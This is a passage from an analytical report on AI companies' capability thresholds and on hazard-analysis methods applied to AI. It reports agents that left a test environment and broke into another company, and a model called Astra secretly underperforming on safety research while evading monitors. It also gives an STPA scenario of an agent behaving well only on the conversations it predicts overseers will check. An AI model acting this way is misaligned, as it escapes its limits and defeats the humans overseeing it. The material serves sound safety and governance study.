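By late 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had thresholds, but Anthropic doubted that its tests could show how close a model was to one. In its 2023 policy, it had promised a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in compute away from danger. In October 2024 it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to provide that margin, and that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some standard ways of getting the best performance from a model. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10 to 30 a year, it grows by a factor of about 3 to 5.5 in six months.

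### Treating an unresolved test as a crossing

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not shown that the model crossed the ASL-3 threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model, but said it could not do so for Opus 4. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also used Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. The trial tested only written plans, which are far from a working weapon, but Anthropic could no longer call the model's help negligible.

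OpenAI took the same step that summer. In June 2025 it announced that its models were approaching the "High" threshold for biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. In July it treated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as High, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google DeepMind reported in August that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had set off the early warning for the same kind of danger.

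"Cannot rule out" became the trigger because of what the tests could measure. If a model fails easy questions about pathogens, that is good evidence that it can't help an attacker much. But a strong model can answer nearly all of them without showing that it could guide an amateur through months of laboratory work. To find out, a company would have to run a long, expensive trial with real people, while newer models kept arriving. The companies added safeguards while the question was still open and assumed the more dangerous answer, as had the physicists who checked whether a bomb could ignite the air.

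The rule was fairly easy to follow in biology because the safeguards did not stop the companies from selling their models. Anthropic's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that scan conversations and block those that seem to involve weapons. The classifiers use computing power and sometimes block a biologist's legitimate question. Eight days before the release, Anthropic revised ASL-3's requirement for protection against theft so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the change minor, but it made the standard easier to meet just before it first applied.

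The classifiers also did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report, which raised its ratings for two of the four threats it covered, though neither went above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Nobody noticed for eleven months that the safeguard was off, much as the operators at Three Mile Island did not know that a valve was open. The lapse may have done no harm, and contractors are less worrying than anonymous members of the public.

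### Astra and "Critical" cyber ability

OpenAI released the first model it treated as having High capability for cyberattacks in February 2026. Six months later, it was testing a much stronger model, Astra. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a goal.

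On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. The company had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model because of its cyber ability.

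OpenAI was already dealing with an incident in which agents running on other models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in for a week, according to Fortune (2026). It then stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to isolate its training systems and improve monitoring. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

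OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public only that summer. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also found new ways to break into a well-protected browser and to take control of an operating system. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the biology designations, but applying the definition of Critical still took some judgement because it refers to "many" systems.

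OpenAI concluded that Astra was safe enough to release, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but refusals alone would still not have been enough. OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitors risky accounts, among other defences.

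OpenAI had also changed its standard for releasing models. In April 2025 it dropped the medium rating, which had been the highest it allowed for a release, and in 2026 it asked whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A company can meet the newer standard with good safeguards, but outsiders have no fixed level to check the company against.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

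Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), published in February, separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved the strictest measures to the industry list, and an appendix explained how some of Anthropic's own commitments would depend on its competitors.

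Anthropic replaced the older promises with two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals for security and safety research. A risk report, published every few months, estimates the danger from all the company's models together, including some it has not released.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, so a model could go a long time without anyone being able to say whether it had crossed one. The company also argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

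The biology tests had shown that the ambiguity was real, but it could equally have justified keeping the old commitment and applying it earlier. The argument about competitors is harder to answer, and also harder to limit, because a company can make it whenever it has a rival. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without clear thresholds the danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he expects companies to change a threshold whenever crossing it seems harmless.

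Anthropic has revised the policy repeatedly since then. The April 2026 versions clarified that the company was still free to pause, and let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May the company redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Some of these changes made the policy stricter, and the company recorded the changes publicly, as it had promised in 2023. Because of these revisions, the threshold a model crosses this year may differ from the one the company announced last year.

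### The threshold for automated AI research

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research changed more often than most. It matters because every other safeguard takes time. If the pace of progress doubles, a six-month gap between tests covers what used to be a year's progress.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two levels. The lower was fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher was dramatically accelerating progress. On 10 February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like.

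METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* then concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim in its February report that the risk from automated research was very low. Claude's scores on most of the relevant tests were already near the maximum, so the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Surveys can be useful, but a survey of 16 people who work with the model every day and own shares in the company is a weak replacement for a test.

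In biology, Anthropic had treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule out a crossing. Here, it found a crossing increasingly difficult to rule out but still declared the threshold uncrossed. It also published a report on the danger that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. That was close to what a crossing would have required, so declaring the threshold uncrossed made less practical difference than it might seem.

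Version 3 replaced the entry-level researcher with a measure of overall pace. By July 2026 the policy gave two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out in detail, has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects two years of baseline progress in a single year.
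- The pace is double both what the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
- If the trend continues, progress will probably accelerate further.

Doubling the pace is much harder than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving her own opinion. Effective compute multiplies training compute by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. Let c be the growth that comes from compute and m the growth that comes from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve k times as fast to double the total:

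c + km = 2(c + m), so k = 2 + c/m

If compute and methods contributed equally in the past, k is 3. Developing better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model these matter equally, so labour has to increase by the square of k, or about ninefold. She allows for k between 2 and 3, which gives a range of four to nine, then raises her guess to about ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold. The match is interesting but not strong evidence, because the model is very simple and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

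### Less than two, or 1.97

In its August 2026 risk report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR saw the private version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. Readers of the public report could not have known whether it was 1.1 or just below the threshold of 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also said Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

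METR published a broader study on the same day, 5 November. A small team had examined Anthropic's internal test results, compute, staffing and surveys over 11 weeks, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and extra training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

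The factor of two is far from exact. Suppose that an index of a model's abilities used to rise by 15 points a year. The estimates would then correspond to these rates:

| Estimate | Factor | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, depending on how METR analysed the tests | 1.1 | 16.5 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 | 21 |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 | 29.6 |
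| The threshold | 2 | 30 |
| Highest, depending on how METR analysed the tests | 2.9 | 43.5 |

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is less than half a point a year, while the choice of analysis changes the result by 27 points. A measurement this uncertain cannot show whether a company has crossed the threshold, but it can show that the company is close, and a policy could reasonably act on that.

Outsiders have to take some of this on trust. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on hidden material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the study but wanted Congress to see the full version.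 An earlier METR report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), states that it relied on Anthropic's own document and that the company could have blocked its publication, though Anthropic made no redactions.

### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn and had to describe its risks to investors. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall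 rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The two judgements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on an expected doubling. This rule is sensible because measurements of progress lag behind the actual pace. If the pace doubled on 1 January, the average over the previous 12 months would be only 1.5 times the old rate on 1 July, and would not reach twice that rate until the following January. A company that waited for the yearly figure would by then have been past the threshold for a year.

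The November decision was therefore a hazard judgement about unfinished systems. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria made a similar judgement, but they published their premises, so sceptics could dispute the claims about immune cells or food. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its forecasts were among the evidence it had asked METR to withhold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

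Even so, the decision is more credible than a reassuring one would have been, because Anthropic had little to gain from telling investors that its work might become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control", although a claim of very rapid progress can also attract investors. Cotra had already concluded from METR's study that Anthropic had passed the threshold.

The policy does not require Anthropic to stop when it meets this threshold. Anthropic plans to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans more security research and systematic checks of whether its models have harmful goals. One goal was already complete. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October an automated system could find ways around the biological weapons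 classifiers at least as well as all the participants in the company's public reward programme combined. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

These steps are meant to help people track the acceleration, and none of them slows it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a policy proposal on the pace of AI development. That pace is becoming harder to measure, according to a November METR study, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

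### The early lists and what happened

We can now compare the hazard lists from 2023 and 2024 with eight developments. A danger counts as "listed" if Shevlane and colleagues or one of the three companies named it in their first document.

| Development by late 2026 | On the early lists? |
|---|---|
| Companies could not rule out serious help with biological weapons | Yes, all four |
| A model reached OpenAI's Critical level for computer attacks | Yes, all four |
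| AI sped up AI research | Yes, though only provisionally at Anthropic |
| Agents left a test environment and broke into another company | In part, under autonomy and computer attacks |
| Models became better at recognising tests | Yes, by Shevlane and colleagues, but no company set a threshold |
| Chatbots proved able to change people's political views in experiments | Yes, by Shevlane and colleagues and OpenAI; OpenAI later dropped it |
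| A model secretly did worse work on safety research | No, only deception in general |
| Chatbots were linked to harm among vulnerable users | No |

Five of the eight developments were at least partly on the companies' lists, one was listed and later dropped, and two were missing. The count depends on which developments are chosen, and a stricter judge would not count the Hugging Face break-in as listed. The companies had considered models that escape and copy themselves, and criminals who use models to attack others. In the break-in, the agents attacked an outside company during a test of their cyber ability, and no criminal was involved.

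In November 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16 per cent when the same kind of work was presented as making AI more capable. Astra did not disclose that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect this. The first hazard lists had omitted underperformance on safety research, but Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage included it among nine pathways to harm about a year before OpenAI observed it. METR assessed that report in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

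No company added harm to vulnerable users to its policy in the same way. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. That October it estimated that 0.15 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Some of them may have found the conversations helpful, and nobody knows how many came to harm. The companies handled this harm, like others that build up one victim at a time, through ordinary product safety rather than through these policies. That division of labour is defensible, but it means that the policies' lists omitted the harm that first led bereaved families to sue.

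OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, but five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own. Google DeepMind's revision also covered models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down, a risk the company had left for later in 2024.

### Early and specific, but still in the companies' hands

The companies wrote their thresholds down well before any model reached them. Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 requirements 20 months after publishing them, within the one to two years it had guessed. The cyber and research thresholds, unlike the phrase "significantly enabling", were specific enough for outsiders to argue about whether a model had crossed them.

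The evidence is stronger for some mechanisms than for others. Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system showed directly that a model could do what OpenAI had feared. The biology warning is still untested, because no attack with mass casualties has followed and nobody can tell how much the classifiers contributed to that. For the research threshold, AI has sped up its own development as predicted, but the catastrophe that this is supposed to make more likely has not happened.

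Companies did change their decisions. They added classifiers and monitoring, and OpenAI paused some training and delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. These were real sacrifices in a very competitive industry. But OpenAI held back its largest runs only after a break-in at another company, so the incident may have mattered as much as the framework. Anthropic weakened the most demanding promise, to stop if safeguards were inadequate, before it had to keep it.

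A false alarm in biology would mainly have wasted computing power and frustrated biologists whose questions the classifiers blocked. In cybersecurity, a false alarm could also leave people less safe. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including that of defenders trying to find flaws before attackers did.

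## Engineering hazard methods applied to general-purpose AI, 2022–2026

The AI companies' capability thresholds covered dangers that somebody had already thought of. Safety engineers usually use a method to find dangers, and several groups have adapted the standard methods to AI models. The earliest attempt predates the thresholds. In 2021 OpenAI was preparing to offer Codex, a language model further trained on public code to write computer programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the July 2021 paper that introduced the model, included a short hazard analysis. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) set out the full method a year later.

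### Testing Codex before analysing it

Nobody knew what Codex could do or how it would fail, so the team tested its abilities before looking for hazards. They ranked programming tasks on two scales. The first was how much the instructions left open, from a request for a single function, which leaves little to decide, to the requirements for an aircraft, which leave almost everything. The second was how much a programmer would have to keep track of, from a few variables that affect one another to processes that run at the same time and must not interfere.

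Codex did fairly well with two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It could follow a simple rule such as never dividing by zero, but it failed at coordinating concurrent processes and struggled to design programs that needed several modules. These limits were approximate, because changing one word in a request could determine whether the code worked.

With no failure rates available, the team used these results to estimate how probable each hazard was. It rated severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The team gave a rating of 1E to the hazard that a malicious group might use Codex to help build an aerospace or weapons system. People could die, but this was improbable because Codex could handle only small, tightly specified tasks. Under the team's rules, a 1E hazard was acceptable after a management review, a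 1D hazard needed a decision by upper management, and a 1C hazard required operations to stop immediately. A better model could therefore move the hazard from 1E to 1C, even if its users and their aims stayed the same. The team wanted OpenAI to keep testing Codex's abilities for as long as it offered the product, which is close to the idea of a capability threshold.

The ratings were still guesses. The team expected limits on use to lower the weapons hazard from 1E to 3E, but it is hard to see why limiting requests would make a weapon less deadly. It rated biased code and buggy code 2B, which called for an immediate stop, and expected safeguards to lower both to 2C, one step below the threshold for stopping.

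The list of hazards has held up better. The closest case to the weapons hazard is a cybercrime described in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000.

| Hazard named by 2022 | What has happened |
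|---|---|
| Code with security flaws | Researchers had already found this in GitHub Copilot, an assistant built on Codex |
| Code that breaches software licences | Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over this in November 2022 |
| Unskilled people gaining the abilities of a state | Partly, in cybercrime but not in weapons |
| Faster development of neural networks | AI has sped up Anthropic's own progress, by METR's estimate |
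| Cheaper deepfakes and disinformation | Common by 2025, but mostly because models make the images, voices and text directly |
| A model that encourages suicide | The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in 2025; the company denied responsibility |

The last entry comes from a table of losses that the OpenAI team intended for all language models. Because the team started from everything that could hurt people, it recorded in 2022 a harm that the company's 2023 safety framework left out. The team correctly predicted harm from deepfakes but was mostly wrong about the mechanism, which it expected to be faster programming.

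The published hazard list for Codex covers the product as it existed at the time, which output code for a person to use rather than running it. The list therefore has no entry for a model that runs its own code and breaks into another company, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

### STPA when the model's abilities are unknown

STPA, a method for finding unsafe control actions, lets an analyst start with the people around an AI model, without needing a list of the model's abilities. An organisation can state which losses it wants to prevent, who may change or stop the model, and how those people find out what it is doing.

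Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the method to an invented intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor chat messages for bomb plots. One line of their analysis runs as follows:

1. *Loss*: a bomb explodes in a crowded area.
2. *Hazard*: the agency has not identified a planned bombing.
3. *Control structure*: human operators can change the agent's instructions or take it out of service. They judge its work by checking a sample of conversations and by following the news.
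4. *Unsafe control action*: the operators fail to take an inadequate agent out of service.
5. *Loss scenario*: the agent can predict which conversations the operators will check, and follows its instructions only on those.

Suppose the agent misses one plot in five overall but none in the sample. The operators will measure a miss rate of zero however many conversations they check. The design therefore needs to prevent the agent from learning which conversations are in the sample.

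The same unsafe control action has more ordinary causes. The operators might miscalculate the error rate, or depend so heavily on the agent that they keep it running despite its mistakes. Or they might decide to change the agent and then wait weeks for approval while the plotters adopt new code words. An agency could fix these problems without any unusual knowledge of the model.

In the last step, the analyst considers unknown abilities using a table of prompts that Barrett and colleagues based on features advanced AI might have, such as goals of its own or awareness of its situation. The analyst asks how each feature could defeat each part of the control loop, much as a HAZOP team applies guide words such as "no" and "more" to every pipe. Like any checklist, the table can miss what nobody has imagined, and STPA does not estimate how likely a model is to have each feature.

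Barrett and colleagues make modest claims for the method, which they did not compare with others. They covered only a simple loop with human controllers, leaving out groups of interacting agents and models that improve themselves. They cite an earlier application of STPA to an AI system, which found causes that a less structured analysis might miss. It is an open question whether the method suits an AI much more capable than its controllers. They suggest that if nobody can draw a control structure that would work, designers have learned that they should not build the system.

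### Probabilities without failure rates

Probabilistic risk assessment, the method used in the 1975 reactor study, estimates the probability of chains of events using failure rates for separate parts. An AI model has no such parts, and further training can change how it behaves. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) keeps the chains of events but replaces precise probabilities with broad bands, such as powers of ten.

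An assessor looks at the system's abilities and knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and which parts of society it could affect. The assessor then traces paths from an ability to the harms it might cause, and from a harm back to the abilities it would need. For each path, the assessor records the evidence and assumptions and chooses bands for likelihood and severity. A workbook combines these into a report card.

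Probability bands represent uncertainty better than precise figures do, but they widen quickly over a chain of steps. If each of three steps has a probability between one in 10 and one in 100, the probability of all three lies between one in 1,000 and one in a million. A range that wide may be enough to separate a serious risk from a negligible one, but it won't show whether a model is slightly above or below a threshold.

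Jackson and her co-authors propose using Bayesian networks for cyber thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probability of another. When new evidence arrives, the analyst updates one node and recalculates the rest.

Take an invented example about phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Before testing a new model, analysts think there is a 30 per cent chance that it writes phishing messages as well as an expert. If it does, they put the chance of a large rise in successful attacks at 50 per cent, and otherwise at 10 per cent. The overall chance of a large rise is

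0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22 per cent

The model then passes a test that 80 per cent of expert-level models would pass, but only 10 per cent of weaker ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is at expert level becomes

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 77 per cent

and the chance of a large rise in attacks goes up to about 41 per cent. A plain capability threshold would record only that the model had passed.

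Jackson and colleagues chose phishing partly because some data on it exist. In one experiment they cite, AI gathered information on targets and wrote to them, and 54 per cent clicked the link. Human experts did about as well, while only 12 per cent clicked the link in ordinary phishing messages. The researchers use the case to show how to break a threshold into measurable parts, and do not propose a definitive threshold.

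A realistic network would need many more numbers. If a node has four states and depends on three others with four states each, someone must supply 192 probabilities for that node alone. Much of this information would have to come from expert opinion. The standard form of the network also can't represent feedback, such as attackers changing tactics when defences improve.

### From expected harm to a test score

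In July 2026 Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive thresholds that could apply to every company. For misuse, they start with expected harm. If criminals make N attempts a year at one kind of attack, each attempt succeeds with probability P, and each success does harm h, then

expected yearly harm = N × P × h

To connect this to a model's abilities, the analyst first chooses attack scenarios and estimates the harm they would do without AI. The analyst then finds a test whose score tracks the relevant ability, and judges how a model with a given score would change N, P or h. Finally, the analyst adds up the extra harm across scenarios and adjusts the total for who can use the model.

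One scenario is an attack on a large company's network, typically to demand a ransom. The baseline is 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, at $4 million each, or $100 billion. In a test on a simulated corporate network, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an attack in 6 of 10 trials. Anterola and colleagues assume that public access to such a model would add 10 per cent more attempts, and that 60 per cent of these would succeed:

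5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

Adding nine other kinds of attack brings the total to $67.9 billion. The paper compares this with $1 billion, the amount of damage that counts as catastrophic under California's AI safety law, SB 53. To bring the harm down to that figure, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows. The comparison is loose, as the paper acknowledges, because the law's figure applies to a single incident and the paper's is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes.

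Most of the inputs are guesses:

| Input | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide damage from cybercrime | $500 billion a year | Surveys and security spending, with a 90 per cent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| Damage from each of ten kinds of attack | $12 billion to $100 billion | Chosen so that the ten add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attempts because of AI | 2 to 20 per cent | Judgement |
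| Success rate of extra attacks on company networks | 60 per cent | Ten trials on a simulated network |
| Harm left if only vetted customers have access | 0.1 to 9 per cent of the public level, depending on the attacker | Judgement |
| Benefit to defenders from AI | None | Simplification |

An earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview had found 3 successes in 10, which would halve the $12 billion. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack. That gave 8.4 per cent, which would reduce the $12 billion to $1.7 billion. They do not resolve the disagreement.

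A more basic problem is that the expected-harm total gives no reason to set the threshold at one test score instead of another. About 73 per cent of the total comes from phishing, simple malware and other crimes that take little skill. In this calculation, a model that never completed the test attack would therefore still cause about $50 billion of extra harm, far above the $1 billion reference.

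Anterola and colleagues justify their lowest cyber threshold without the dollar figures. A model crosses it when its rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero in a fixed number of trials with a fixed amount of computing. No model had completed the attack before 2026, so the first completions marked a real change. The rule would also have treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 trials, and OpenAI applied the safeguards for its High level. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic's policy no longer covered cyberattacks, so it required nothing.

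The paper finds too little evidence to set a figure for biology. For AI that speeds up AI research, it replaces expected harm with the pace of progress as the measure. Anthropic's threshold is twice the normal pace for a year, and OpenAI's is five times the 2024 pace for several months. If "several" means three, both give 12 months of extra progress, since (2 − 1) × 12 = (5 − 1) × 3. The paper proposes the fivefold threshold as a common minimum. It estimates that Mythos Preview represented about 2.7 times the earlier pace.

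### What the law asks companies to look for

The EU published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also list other risks their model could create, decide which are large enough to matter across society, and write scenarios for those. This search could in principle have identified the harm to vulnerable chatbot users that the companies' own lists left out. The Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that it does not define this standard and that experts have not agreed on one.

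SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, is narrower. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they set and apply thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. A developer can therefore comply without looking for other ways its models could cause a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues add that California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but not for falling short of a shared minimum.

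### Preparing a response without a forecast

Governments could also prepare for AI crises without first deciding which is most likely. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, borrow this approach from defence and emergency planning. Here a capability is something a government can do, such as shutting down a data centre, not something a model can do.

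Planners can ask who would notice if an unreleased AI model copied itself to rented computers, which agency would take charge, and what legal power that agency would have to make the owner switch the computers off. The answers are useful even if nobody can say how probable the event is. Ranking threats by probability can leave gaps. Britain, for example, prepared for an influenza pandemic and then faced COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms.

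The method has three steps. Planners first build a varied library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm. They then check every government capability against every scenario, asking whether the capability would apply, whether officials could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also score the capability's effectiveness and side effects. Finally, they choose a rule, such as preferring capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire.

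In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and joint international action placed near the top under most ranking rules. When they counted only capabilities that could change the outcome of a crisis, containing a deployed AI model ranked first. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so lacking any one of them might cause the whole response to fail.

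These results are tentative because the researchers assigned the ratings themselves and rated each capability at most twice. In a full exercise with 28 scenarios, each complete set of ratings would require 1,820 assessments. The method still requires some prediction. If every scenario counts equally, whoever chooses the scenarios also decides which dangers count most. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which skewed the list toward it. The method also does not determine when a government should start paying for a capability. Still, naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis costs little and would be worth doing even if the rankings were wrong.

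### Do the numbers help?

Jackson and colleagues convened 22 experts to discuss how to model risks from AI. The argument for estimating these risks numerically is that people then have to state their assumptions. Two people who use a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" may not notice that they disagree until each has to write down a probability. A quantitative model can also show which stage of an attack is the bottleneck, and therefore where a safeguard would reduce risk the most.

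The experts also had serious doubts, and some thought that a more detailed model might give a false sense of accuracy when the data behind it are poor. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of floods, but the AI catastrophes in question have not happened, and the models are needed before they do. Most current models also treat the stages of an attack as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Because human experts are scarce, some researchers have used language models instead to estimate the dangers of AI.

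The calculation for Mythos Preview supports both sides. Because the researchers wrote down their numbers, anyone can see that two estimates of the same success rate differ by a factor of seven. But a reader who sees only the $67.9 billion total will think it was measured.

Numerical risk estimates are probably more useful for comparing safeguards than for deciding whether an AI model has exceeded a risk threshold. Two risk models can produce very different estimates of yearly damage and still identify the same safeguard as preventing the most harm. WASH-1400's ranking of causes also held up better than its frequency estimate, but that study had real failure rates for many parts, so a ranking based only on expert opinion deserves less trust.

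The Codex analysis is the only one of these methods that accompanied a real product. Later events have confirmed several of the hazards it listed, which shows that the list was good but not that the safeguards worked. The STPA example is invented, the Bayesian network for phishing is a demonstration, and the expected-harm calculation is presented as an illustration. Capability-based planning has long been used in defence and emergency management, but its only use in AI is this small pilot. Evaluators already run the test of complete cyberattacks, but no authority can yet make companies act on the result.

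Better data may come from the serious-incident reports that SB 53 and the AI Act require from companies. Anterola and colleagues hope these reports will eventually replace some of their guesses.

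## What happens when old forecasts are scored, 2002–2026

The Asilomar letter, grey goo and the early reactor studies are famous partly because they were dramatic, so they can't show how often warnings about new technology come true. Finding that out requires checking every entry in a set of old forecasts, including the dull ones. A few researchers have done this since 2002. Most of the forecasts they scored were about what technology would be able to do, and only a few were about harm.

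### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower.

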